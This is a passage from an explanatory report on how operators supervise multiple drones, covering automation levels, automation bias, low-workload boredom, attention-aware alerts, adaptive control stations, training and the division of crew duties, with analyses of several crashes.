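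However, the Fort Campbell result comes from only two people. Their vehicles cost only about $750 to $3,900 each, so a commander could let one fail while attending to something more important. A workload estimate also cannot show whether the commander noticed every robot that needed help. In the experiment with four combat aircraft, for example, the longest waits occurred when operators were doing nothing.

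A count of "one person" can also leave out the people who look after the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its work among five roles: a commander who planned the mission, an operator who worked under the commander, a swarm health engineer, an operations officer and field support staff. That team's ratio of robots to operators would be high, but it would exclude the people responsible for the robots' health or their handling in the field.

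### When two aircraft need help at once

The waits in a queueing model are averages over routine requests, but an emergency can take far longer to handle. The Predator crew of March 2016 took about 12 minutes to get from a locked console to a working one. If an operator with four aircraft spent 12 minutes on one of them, the other three would all exceed a neglect time of two minutes.

Two emergencies at once are rarer, but they matter in a large operation. Suppose an operator supervises ten aircraft, and each has one emergency per 500 flying hours that takes 12 minutes to resolve. The operator will face an emergency every 50 hours on average. If emergencies are independent, the chance that one of the other nine aircraft has an emergency during those 12 minutes is about 0.4%, so an overlap occurs roughly once every 14,000 hours. A single operator might never experience one, but a company with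 100 such positions staffed around the clock would have one about every six days.

Real emergencies often share a cause. A thunderstorm, a failed satellite link or a sudden airspace closure can affect every aircraft in an area. If ten aircraft each need 20 seconds of the operator's attention at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes. The Reaper that stalled in Nevada hit the ground in less than half that time, 88 seconds after its unexpected climb began.

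Handing some of the aircraft to a colleague relieves one operator but suddenly increases the other's load. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of simulated drones and reported the colour of the one that disappeared. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when it had already been at the larger size. When it had grown by only two or four, they generally rated their workload no higher than when its size had stayed the same. The task involved only watching, and the effects of small changes were modest, but the results suggest that, when circumstances allow, a colleague should take over a few aircraft at a time.

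Utilization in routine flight is therefore a poor basis for a safety limit. It is better to compare the longest time an aircraft in trouble can wait with the time the operator would need to deal with everything ahead of it in the queue. An aircraft that can circle or land safely when nobody responds may be able to wait for many minutes. If an aircraft is descending towards high ground with 20 seconds left, as at Creech, an operator who is already helping another aircraft may not respond in time.

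## Does automating more of the work remove the problem?

An operator who is busy with one aircraft cannot help another, so designers try to build aircraft that need less help. Flight control is the clearest case for automation, because flying by hand leaves little attention for anything else. Flight control was automatic in all nine sets of results that Cummings and colleagues compared in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

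For that reason, the comparison cannot show how much automatic flight control helps. Accident records give some evidence that it does help, since human factors accounted for a smaller share of accidents with the Shadow, which lands automatically, than with the Hunter. In the Illinois experiments, the autopilot also left student pilots more attention for the camera.

A working autopilot did not prevent the Predator crash in October 2009, because the pilot still had to judge whether the aircraft's height was safe. Automating the navigation and mission loops could relieve the operator of some of these judgements, but it can also add new ones.

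### Four levels of help with one attack

When Cummings and Mitchell measured how long four combat aircraft waited for help, they also tested how far to automate the mission loop. They used a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment). *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of the same 12 operators.

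Flight control was fully automatic in every condition, and navigation was partly automatic. The aircraft had 19 targets to attack in 30 minutes, each within its own time window. Three people used each of four aids, which correspond roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Aid | What the computer did | Score in the harder session |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed times and the next action as text | In between |
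| Timeline | Showed the same information as coloured bars | In between |
| Recommendations | Added a forecast of busy periods and suggested moving targets' times | Lowest |
| Automatic firing | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it | Highest |

Operators earned points for destroying targets and checking the damage, and lost points for hits by enemy defences, late returns and attacks on the wrong target. Scores fell significantly when the number of unexpected events rose from 7 to 13 (p = 0.001). The type of aid had a weaker effect, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076).

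The four groups did about equally well in the easier session, but the group with recommendations did worst in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell state that it scored significantly below all the others, but Mitchell and colleagues report a significant difference only from the group with automatic firing (p = 0.032). Each group had three people, so one unusually weak operator could lower a group's average a lot.

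### Perfecting the schedule

The poor result for recommendations surprised the researchers, who had designed the aid to reduce workload. The aid highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and dimmed the rest of the timeline. It then suggested asking for a later attack time for one of the targets, which solved one conflict but could create another later.

Operators had to request each delay from an outside authority. A request was almost certain to succeed if made at least 15 minutes before the deadline, and certain to fail if made at the deadline. In the harder session, operators with recommendations made the most requests. Average requests per session ranged from 1 to 27 across the eight combinations of aid and difficulty.

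Mitchell and colleagues describe operators who kept asking for a particular delay until the last possible moment while other aircraft needed attention. They rarely considered how a delay would affect later targets. They also treated a busy period forecast 15 minutes ahead as if it were as certain as one in the next five minutes, although they knew later forecasts were less reliable. People who had only the table never tried to smooth out future work and asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a target.

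The timeline drew attention away from the map as well. Many operators who had the timeline, with or without recommendations, scheduled their attacks from it and rarely looked at where the aircraft were. They often flew aircraft straight through areas covered by enemy defences. Some tried to fire when the timeline showed that an attack was due, but found the aircraft circling at a different target.

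This is one of the closest experimental matches to the claim that crews neglect an inner loop while occupied with an outer one. The operators were working on the mission schedule while the navigation loop needed attention. However, the evidence is the experimenters' description of what they saw, with no count of how often each operator neglected navigation.

### Dropping an aircraft to save the others

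In the harder session, some operators reached cognitive saturation and responded in one of two ways. Cummings and Mitchell illustrate each response with one operator's flight paths.

One operator lost track of the right route for an aircraft, tried several wrong ones and then gave up on the aircraft, which circled for more than seven minutes and missed its three remaining targets. Meanwhile, he kept two of the other aircraft close to their best routes. The second operator tried to look after all four. He left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed, sent another through a defended area and missed six targets in all. When he finally stopped trying to attack with one aircraft, he did much better with the other three.

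Cummings and Mitchell conclude that an overloaded operator does better by concentrating on fewer aircraft for a while. That is plausible, but two examples are too few to establish it, and the better operator may have been more skilled. The strategy also relied on automatic flight control, which let the neglected aircraft circle safely. If that aircraft had been descending towards a hill, it would have crashed during the seven minutes he ignored it.

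### Did the operators trust the computer too much?

Automation bias means accepting a computer's recommendation or action without adequate checking. MAUVE tested for it by removing targets from the attack plan during a session. A chat message and a sound alerted the operator to each change, but the automatic firing system would still attack the removed target unless the operator intervened.

Operators mistakenly destroyed eight removed targets, seven of them in the harder session. Each of the 12 operators had about three chances to make this mistake in that session, so they made it about one time in five. The group with automatic firing made more of these mistakes than the groups with the timeline or recommendations, which Cummings and Mitchell take as evidence of automation bias.

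The group with the table, who fired every weapon themselves, made the most errors, though the differences between aids were far from significant (p = 0.878). An operator who forgets that a target is off the list might fire on it manually or fail to veto an automatic attack, so the error count does not separate automation bias from ordinary forgetting. Operators with automatic firing also correctly cancelled 13 attacks. They used the veto box for five and took the extra steps of removing the target from the aircraft's plan for the other eight, which suggests that they did not trust the automation blindly.

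The group with automatic firing got the highest ratings for understanding the current situation, though they were no better at anticipating what would happen next. These ratings should also be treated with care, because accounts of their source differ. Cummings and Mitchell say they came from questions in the chat window, whereas Mitchell and colleagues say they came from observers and that the team had dropped the questions because the two measures disagreed.

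The observers' rating depended partly on how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. A computer that fires by itself prevents many of those waits, whether or not the operator is paying attention, so the higher rating may partly reflect the automation. The operators whose computer fired for them still answered chat questions about as slowly as the people with the table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of a system takes effort even when one is not operating it.

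### Consent or exception?

The MAUVE results seem to support management by exception, which its automatic firing used. Earlier work by Ruff and colleagues (2002) supported management by consent, which gave the best performance and situation awareness in their simulation of up to four aircraft. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Ruff's group for the same conclusion, but Cummings and Mitchell report that that study found no difference.

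The two experiments compared different things. The MAUVE aid closest to management by consent only recommended a change. The operator then had to request it, and the request could be refused. Under true management by consent, the computer carries out its proposal as soon as the operator agrees. MAUVE's automatic firing followed fixed rules and went wrong mainly when the orders changed. Ruff's group also tested unreliable aids, which lowered trust and performance.

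A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose a computer proposes 100 actions, 95 of them right. The operator has time to review 80 and judges all of those correctly. Under management by exception the other 20 go ahead, and on average one of them is wrong. Under management by consent the 20 lapse, and the operator loses 19 right actions on average. Exception is then better only if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as the loss of a right one. If the computer is right with probability q, the limit is

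q/(1 − q)

Under management by exception, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator is too busy to respond, this is better than waiting for consent only when a wrong action is not too much worse than a missed correct one. The limit is about 6.5 times worse for a computer that is right 87% of the time, and 1.5 times for one that is right 60% of the time. An unnecessary photograph does little harm, so management by exception suits much reconnaissance even with a mediocre computer. An attack on friendly troops may be thousands of times worse than a missed target, which would rule out management by exception even with a very good computer. Cummings and Mitchell reach a similar view.

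This limit stays the same however many actions the operator has time to review. But the choice between the two methods matters less when the operator can review more actions, because both methods give the same result for every action the operator reviews. This may be one reason why the MAUVE groups differed little in the easier session.

The calculation assumes that an operator who approves a proposal has checked it. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap (2006) in which that assumption failed. Operators supervised four, six or eight combat aircraft under management by consent. The proposals were usually right, and the operators got used to accepting them without checking, so management by consent worked like management by exception with an added button press. With more automation, the operators attacked more objects that were not targets.

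In the most serious case that Cummings and colleagues cite, US Patriot missile batteries working under management by exception shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Cummings and colleagues present this as automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. Even a sceptical operator might not have found the error in 15 seconds.

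### Four hours with almost nothing to do

If automation works well, the operator may have too little to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) studied this with 30 people at MIT. Each spent four hours supervising a simulated network of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner assigned the vehicles and prompted the operator to review its schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room with their phones, books and laptops. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

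The task required less than 2% of the operators' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours, but they spent 11.4% of it working, about 27 minutes. Time spent working was much the same whether the planner prompted a review every 10 minutes or every 30, because operators requested new schedules and extra searches that the task did not require.

Hart used video recordings to classify their attention:

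- For 34% of the time it was directed, which means that they were looking at the interface and doing nothing else.
- For 22% it was divided, as when they ate or talked while watching the screen.
- For 44% they were distracted and not looking at the interface at all. Most of this time went on things like email, homework and reading.

Directed attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, which describes a four-hour experiment with the same review intervals, reports that people generally reacted to the system's prompts faster as the session went on, probably partly because of practice. The two trends are compatible because prompts draw a distracted operator's attention back, but the operator gets no such prompt when a display shows a wrong height.

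Hart's operators did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload. She concludes that low workload does not necessarily lower performance. Her experiment could not directly test whether performance falls as workload decreases, because all three groups ended up equally busy.

People who paid more attention tended to do better, although the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056). The winner had directed attention 75% of the time. The runner-up spent almost 40% of the session in a political argument with his back to the screen, but he turned round to check it about 42 times an hour during the argument.

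That is one look every 86 seconds on average. The random-glance formula gives him a 3% chance of missing something that stayed on the screen for five minutes and a 79% chance of missing something that lasted 20 seconds. His habit suited a mission in which targets remained available for a long time, but it would not have protected the aircraft at Creech.

Operators who made more work for themselves found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles spent less time tracking targets. Each extra percentage point of time spent working went with a loss of about 0.6 points in tracking. Hart attributes this to operators interrupting a planner that tracked well if left alone. This is a correlation, so operators may also have intervened more because the tracking was going badly.

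### Tired operators and unreliable advice

Giving operators a slow, steady supply of tasks does not guarantee that they pay attention either. Wohleber et al. gave 131 students about two simple tasks a minute for two hours while they supervised four simulated aircraft. In the harder of the two main tasks, a computer marked the tanks it classified as hostile in an image, and the student had to decide whether to authorize the strike. Friendly tanks looked only slightly different from hostile ones. The computer's recommendations were right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

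With the less reliable computer, accuracy on this task held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level, a very large drop. The more reliable computer reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the easier task, counting diamonds, accuracy was mostly back to its starting level in the second hour. The late recovery suggests that motivation contributed to the decline, because students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearly finished.

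Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to save effort by accepting more of the computer's recommendations. On the tank task, the students accepted fewer as time went on, even when the computer was usually right. The researchers suggest that judging the recommendations had become an extra task, which tired students dropped. Boredom can therefore make people ignore good automation as well as trust bad automation.

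The participants in both experiments had little at stake, and most were students. Operators of real aircraft have stronger reasons to stay alert, but they also work longer shifts, and many already report boredom.

### Fewer events and harder ones

Better automation usually deals with the easy problems first. Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft. Each aircraft has ten routine events an hour, which take the operator 20 seconds each, and one hard problem every ten hours, which takes five minutes. New software then handles 99% of the routine events and none of the hard problems.

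| | Ten aircraft, before | Ten aircraft, after | 100 aircraft, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine events per hour | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Hard problems per hour | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Share of time the operator is busy | 64% | 9% | 89% |
| Share of that work spent on hard problems | 13% | 94% | 94% |

For an operator with ten aircraft, the new software turns a fairly busy job into one almost as empty as Hart's. The operator still faces one hard problem an hour but handles one routine event instead of 100, so they get far less practice with the controls and have far fewer reasons to look at each aircraft. If the company then gives the operator 100 aircraft, the work is heavy again and nearly all of it is difficult, and a hard problem will usually arrive while the operator is busy with another.

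The numbers in this example are invented, and good software would also solve some hard problems. But the example shows why a large fall in routine work is weak evidence that one person can safely supervise many more aircraft. The 2024 crash in Africa is consistent with this, because the wrong throttle setting did no harm until the pilot took over.

The same shift is reaching pilots on board the aircraft. Ernst and colleagues expect planning and managing escort drones' tasks to become a main function of fighter pilots, as cockpit automation makes traditional flying less important. These pilots would have a large new mission loop as well as an inner loop on which their own lives depend.

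### Planners that learn

Newer planners use machine learning to make proposals that people once had to make. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *GURU*. The system, built by their company, MSBAI, coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Learned models propose actions, a separate program checks each important action against fixed limits, and a validated algorithm makes the final decision on safety. A person sets the goals, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

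The separate check is useful because a learned model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions its training did not cover, and a second model with similar training may make the same error. Grosvenor and colleagues therefore argue that language models should not make consequential safety decisions, though they can help people state what they want and review evidence.

Grosvenor and colleagues describe their evidence as concerning the reliability of workflows, which is a separate question from whether one person can keep up with the approvals. If each of 200 aircraft needed one 20-second approval an hour, the approvals would take about 67 minutes of the operator's time each hour. The operator would have to approve actions in batches or without reading them, or the system would have to require fewer approvals.

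The approvals may also become harder to judge. A program that enforces physical limits can reject a route that runs into a hill, but it may accept a safe route to the wrong road. Once the software has removed the obvious mistakes, the ones that reach the operator will tend to look reasonable. MAUVE also suggests that a planner that keeps offering improvements could keep the operator working on the plan instead of watching the aircraft. Both are predictions from older work, and testing them would require measuring where operators look and what they miss while using such a planner.

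### Removing a demand or hiding it

Whether automation saves attention depends on how much checking and repair it leaves behind. Let h be the time a task takes by hand, c the time needed to check the automation's work, p the chance that it needs correcting and r the time a correction takes. Automation reduces the operator's work only if

h > c + p × r

Suppose planning a route by hand takes 60 seconds, checking an automatic one takes 15, and 2% of automatic routes need five minutes of correction. Automation then cuts the average time per route from 60 seconds to 21. If more than 15% of the routes needed correction, automation would take longer than planning by hand. Wohleber et al. cite a review of 20 studies in which aids that were right less than about 70% of the time were worse than having no aid.

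An operator who stops checking seems to save the full 60 seconds, and most flights will go well, but one route in 50 is still wrong and nobody is looking for it. In that case the automation has hidden a demand, because the operator still needs to check the route but nothing prompts them to.

Automating a task removes the demand on the operator's attention when the automation can detect its own failures and either deal with them or keep the aircraft safe until somebody responds. It also needs any information that would change the decision. MAUVE's automatic firing system could detect when an aircraft had reached its target, but not that a commander had cancelled the attack, so the operator still had to remember the cancellation message even though they no longer had to press the button.

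The same control loop can contain some demands that automation removes and others that it leaves. An autopilot that corrects for gusts spares the pilot hundreds of small movements, and nobody has to check each one. But someone still has to check that the altitude it holds will clear the ground ahead. Automating that check would take terrain data, an accurate position, and either a warning that reaches the pilot in time or an automatic climb.

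## What helps an operator return to the loop that needs attention?

A terrain warning can fail even when it sounds in time, because a busy pilot may not notice it or may put off responding to it. Designers have therefore tried to build systems that track the operator's attention as well as the aircraft, and step in when the operator seems to be losing track of what the aircraft is doing.

### An alert that depends on where the operator looks

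In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) at the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted the idea of fan-out, the number of vehicles a person can supervise. Their model estimates, moment by moment, whether the person will keep a particular aircraft out of danger.

*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, describes a simulator in which one person supervises five aircraft and steers them around 18 circular hazard areas. Every four seconds, one of these areas jumps to a new place. When an aircraft reaches its target, the person searches a photograph for an object such as a ship. The map accepts no commands during the search, but the aircraft keep moving, so the navigation loop and the mission loop compete directly.

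1. The software detects that an aircraft's path crosses a hazard and works out how long the aircraft will take to get there. This is the neglect time.
2. An eye tracker records how long the operator takes to look at the objects involved. This stands in for the wait that occurs when an operator has not noticed a problem.
3. The software counts the operator's fixations (pauses of the gaze) on unrelated objects. This stands in for the queue of other work.
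4. Every half second, the model combines these inputs into a probability that the aircraft will suffer damage.
5. If the probability passes a threshold, the hazard flashes blue.

Suppose an aircraft will reach a hazard in 30 seconds. One operator has already looked at the hazard, while another has looked at ten other things instead. An ordinary alert would flash for both, but an alert based on this model is more likely to flash only for the second.

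Breslow and colleagues found that the alerts halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts, but this comparison doesn't show whether the eye tracker contributed to the reduction.

Gartenberg and colleagues came closer to testing the eye tracker's contribution. One group of students got a simple alert, in which a hazard flashed as soon as an aircraft's path crossed it, about 41 seconds before the aircraft could reach it. For the other group, the hazard flashed when the model predicted that the student would miss it, about 27 seconds before the aircraft could reach it. Aircraft suffered damage an average of 2.7 times with the simple alert and 3.8 times with the model's. With 45 students, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31), but the result gives no reason to prefer the eye tracker.

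The two alerts failed in different ways. Students with the early alert more often looked at the hazard, turned to something else and did not come back in time. They put off a flagged hazard about 12 times on average, compared with 5 for those with the later alert. Students with the later alert acted sooner once they had looked, but seem to have missed the flash more often (p = 0.07). Gartenberg and colleagues suggest combining an early alert with an urgent one, but they did not test the combination.

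Another experiment with 22 students compared the model's alert with one that flashed a random hazard at the same moments. Students had about twice as many damage events with the random alert (4.0 against 1.9), and they looked at 25% of its flashes, compared with 61% for the model's alert. The experiment had no group without alerts, so some of the difference in damage may come from the random alert doing harm rather than the model's alert helping.

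The simple alert had an advantage in this simulator because the simulator had exact data on every path and hazard. A real terrain warning may also sound when a pilot is descending towards a hill but intends to level off above it. An eye tracker could then help suppress warnings about ground the pilot has already seen.

But an operator can look at a hazard without recognizing it. The crew in the October 2009 crash had charts in front of them and thought their height was adequate, so an eye tracker might have classified them as attentive. The model also needs data showing that the aircraft is heading for a hazard before it can predict that the operator will miss it. A control station that can run the model for terrain could therefore also give a simple terrain alert.

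### Computing which vehicle comes next

An alert points to one hazard. Crandall and colleagues went further and calculated which vehicle an operator should attend to at each moment, using their simulated search of a building by ground robots. Their model has four parts:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator is helping it
- how it changes when the operator leaves it alone
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
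- which robot the operator chooses

They measured all four in people supervising eight robots. They then kept the first three parts fixed, changed the fourth and simulated the result.

To limit the number of strategies, the researchers sorted robots into five conditions and always ranked those making good progress last. The other four conditions can be ranked in 24 ways. With a separate ranking for each of the eight minutes, that makes 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible strategies. They searched these for a good one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, mixes and alters the best candidates.

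The best strategy gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, when people had tended to send in too many. The model predicted that following it would raise the score by nearly three points and cut the number of lost robots by more than half.

Twelve new people then tried three versions of the display: one where they chose robots freely, one where the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, and one where the computer chose for them. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.609), though the average was lowest when the computer chose.

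The main reason seems to be that people who had not chosen a robot needed time to work out what it was doing. They spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose freely, but the model used the same time for both cases. The predictions were also sensitive to small changes in equipment. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original predictions inaccurate. With the correct times, the model predicted the results reasonably well.

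Highlighting the robot that the computer recommended did not improve scores either. People agreed with the computer's choice about 60% of the time when they could see it and about 50% when they could not, so the highlights changed perhaps one choice in ten. Eight of the 12 participants preferred the version with highlights, and several said it drew their attention to a robot they might have missed. But people reported the lowest workload when the computer chose the robot for them.

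Crandall and colleagues favour recommendations because an operator can ignore a bad one. That argument is sound when conditions can change in ways the model leaves out, but it is based on how models fail and what users prefer. The scores do not show that guidance works better, though with only 12 people the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Control stations that react to workload

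Other researchers have tried to make the control station respond to how busy the operator is. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested this in South Korea with 30 people, each supervising six simulated aircraft. Whenever an aircraft entered a mission zone, the person had to decide whether a photograph contained a named target and click a button before the aircraft left. Each person had 170 of these missions.

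The adaptive station added four features. Two changed the colour of a time bar or control panel when time was running out, and one displayed the seconds remaining. The fourth marked the aircraft to deal with first, based on the time left, the operator's gaze and how long that operator usually took.

| Measure | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
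| Missions completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Time per mission | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Share of time blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Share of time with the gaze fixed | 69.4% | 69.2% |

All the differences except the last two were statistically significant, but the gains were small. Participants completed about three more missions out of 170. The features were tested only together, so the gain may have come mostly from showing the time left, which needs no eye tracker. Participants rated the panels' changing colours the most helpful feature (1.27 points, where 1 means "a little helpful") and gave the priority marker only 0.40.

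Practice may also explain part of the gain. The paper's procedure puts the conventional station first, although its results section describes a random order.

The physiological signals were harder to interpret. In the team's earlier work, people with a high workload blinked less, kept their gaze fixed for more of the time and had wider pupils. In 2019 the pupils narrowed on the adaptive station, which suggests a lower workload, but pupils also respond to light, and the two stations' different colours may have affected them. Lim and colleagues had also expected blinking to increase, but if anything it decreased.

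Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, proposes combining physiological and behavioural data so that an estimate of the operator's workload does not depend on a single measure. However, Devlin and colleagues point out that a change in workload can affect performance later, so an operator may cope with a busy spell and then do worse once it is over. A station that reacted only to current workload would therefore withdraw its help too soon.

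An overload detector would also produce many false alarms if overload is rare. Among the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, 3.2% of workload estimates showed overload. At that rate, a detector that recognized 90% of overloaded moments and wrongly reported overload in 10% of the others would be correct in fewer than one in four of its reports. A change of colour at the wrong moment does little harm, but a station that took over a task after each report would keep changing the division of work between pilot and automation, which is one cause of mode confusion.

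In the experiment with four combat aircraft, operators were often idle while an aircraft waited for them. Even a perfect measure of workload would miss such lapses. A station that adapts to measured workload could help an overloaded operator, but it might classify a complacent one as having spare capacity.

### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who has been away from the displays, even for a minute, has to find out what changed. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) built a timeline for this purpose, with icons for important events such as an attack on a convoy or a change in a data link. For most icons, selecting one showed the event's details on the main map for five seconds.

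In a test, twelve people acted as commanders of a simulated drone team protecting a convoy, and half of them had the timeline. The experimenters called them into another room three times during each session to do puzzles for a minute, but technical problems spoiled the data from the third interruption.

The timeline did not significantly change how quickly people resumed work or how good their decisions were. Decisions tended to be better with it, especially complex ones, but military participants who had it took 25 seconds longer to recover than those without it. Only six of the 12 participants were military, all of them officer cadets, so that figure is very uncertain. Even so, a 25-second delay would have used up all the time the crew had at Creech.

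Only two people used the timeline. It was on a tablet, away from the large wall displays, and participants found it distracting to look back and forth. Most relied on their memory of the map from before they left. Scott and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which a tool that replayed past states of the map was more successful. The tool helped most when operators had missed complex changes, and jumping to a chosen event worked better than watching a sped-up replay.

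A crew change resembles a long interruption, so a similar tool might help an incoming crew. But a list of events would have been of limited use in October 2009, because the Predator's altitude had not changed and the danger came from the ground rising beneath its path. The display would have had to calculate the clearance above the ground ahead and show that it was shrinking, or show that the aircraft was below its minimum safe altitude.

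### Maps, video and a miniature city

A three-dimensional display could make such a danger visible without subtraction. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents one for drones that inspect buildings. The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature city with the drones, their routes and the surfaces they have scanned. Alongside it are a flat map, a status board and the video from a selected drone. The pilot can zoom in on a drone, fly it by hand or draw it a new route, then zoom out again. Meanwhile, the other drones continue automatically, and hold position or return home if they have a serious problem.

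Six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions. The researchers paused each mission three times and hid the display. They then asked about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (1 is best) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
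| Awareness of the drones' status (1 is best) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Reported workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, pilots still followed the inspection fairly well but lost track of which drones were in trouble. We would expect this if the mission holds attention better than the inner loops and health monitoring do. The evidence is not conclusive, because larger fleets also had more GPS faults, which made the questions about the drones harder.

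Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. But pilots' awareness of the drones' status had already fallen by ten drones, so a limit closer to five is the safer reading. Going from 10 to 15 drones also raised the total number of points inspected by only about 100, compared with about 184 when going from 5 to 10.

The pilots used the miniature city more than any other part of the display. One said that seeing a drone beside a building gave him enough confidence to fly without watching the video. This suggests a similar view of mountains could have helped the Predator crew. However, the experiment did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary display, so it does not show that the 3D view improved the pilots' awareness.

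The design work did reveal a risk that helping pilots concentrate on one drone could make them forget the rest. In an early version, selecting a drone made the display centre on it, turn, zoom in and follow it. Pilots complained that they lost their sense of the wider mission, so the researchers made the movement gentler.

Showing more of what the automation is doing can also add to the operator's work. One pilot turned off the scan data to reduce clutter, while another confused it with the planned route and became unsure what a drone was doing. Written explanations would add work too. If ten aircraft each displayed one explanation a minute, and each explanation took five seconds to read, the operator would spend 50 seconds of every minute reading. It would make more sense to explain only the actions that the operator needs to check or did not expect.

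### Training crews to look away from the mission

Training affects attention less directly, because it has to change operators' habits before the flight. The US Air Force trained Predator crews to manage their attention and prioritize tasks, which may have contributed to the fall in operators' accidents that Nullmeyer and Montijo reported for fiscal years 2007 and 2008.

The fall is encouraging but weak evidence that the training worked. The Air Force Safety Center had attributed 12 accidents mainly to operators over the previous three years, an average of four a year. Even at that rate, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer in any one year. Crews, equipment and missions may also have changed, and no comparable group went without the training.

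The US Navy has paid for a training tool aimed more specifically at attention. TIER1 Performance's *Focusing Attention on What Matters Most* describes ATTICUS, a project that began in 2016 for naval drone operators who have to watch an area while dealing with other tasks and interruptions. Its game-like scenarios adapt to the learner. TIER1 is promoting its own work, so the claim that such training is effective needs independent evidence.

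Based on the SEEV model, training could help pilots direct their attention, but its effects may wear off. An instructor can teach a pilot that the height display matters, and can insert rare faults into simulator sessions so that the pilot expects them. Over hundreds of uneventful hours, the pilot then learns not to expect faults. Short refresher sessions with unexpected faults would therefore probably be more useful than a single course.

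Training also needs to give crews a specific rule, such as comparing the aircraft's height with that of the ground ahead before answering a non-urgent message, and again every few minutes. This is easier to practise, and easier for an instructor to check, than a general instruction to pay attention to the aircraft, which doesn't specify when to stop watching the van.

### Giving one person the flight path

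A crew can also protect the inner loops by making one person responsible for them. The captain of Eastern flight 401 had not given anyone that responsibility. In October 2009, the outgoing sensor operator mentioned the terrain to his successor but not to the new pilot.

The random-glance formula shows why a clear assignment may matter more than extra people. Suppose two crew members each compare height and terrain every 20 minutes on average. If their glances are independent, the chance that neither checks in ten minutes is 37%, compared with 61% for one person alone. If one of them instead takes responsibility and checks every two minutes on average, the chance falls below 1%. Without an assignment, a second person could add no benefit, because each may look less often, believing the other is watching.

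The person assigned to watch the flight path must also be free to set the mission aside. A Reaper pilot both controls the aircraft and commands the mission, so giving the pilot this task adds a duty without removing one. During a busy spell, the mission coordinator or sensor operator could answer questions about the video while the pilot watched the aircraft. The crew would have to agree on this beforehand, and the person watching the aircraft would need authority to interrupt.

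A dedicated watcher with no other work might soon become distracted, as Hart's participants did. It is probably better to give the duty to someone who has other light work, and to rotate it on long flights. The arrangement also requires more staff, because one person can no longer supervise ten aircraft if each needs its own watcher.

### What would have helped the crews that crashed?

The experiments with alerts, recommendations, adaptive stations, timelines and miniature cities all took place in simulators. Most participants were students or others without drone experience, although FleetScape's participants were experienced pilots. Training and the division of crew duties can be tried in real operations immediately, but the evidence for them comes mainly from accident histories rather than controlled tests.

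The accident reports allow a rough judgement about two of the remedies.

| Accident | Would a better alert have helped? | Would assigning the flight path to one person have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, October 2009 | Probably, with two minutes' notice | Probably, since there were 13 minutes in which to check |
| Creech, December 2014 | Possibly, if it combined height and rate of descent | Only if that person watched the descent almost continuously |
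| Arizona, May 2023 | Probably, if it came a minute before the sensor operator's warning | Possibly, if that person compared the selected height with the hills |
| Nevada, June 2016 | Possibly, since the first stall warnings were silent | Possibly, but the crew had only 28 seconds after the first warning |
| Nogales, April 2006 | Possibly, if it had clearly identified the stopped engine | Probably not, because the pilot saw the descent but not its cause |
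| Predator, March 2016 | No, because no readings were reaching the crew | No, for the same reason |

Each of these crews was flying a single aircraft, so software that ranks vehicles, like Crandall and colleagues', would not have helped them. They would have needed software that ranks the tasks within one aircraft, which requires estimates of how urgent a climb, a checklist and a message are. None of these experiments tested task-ranking software.

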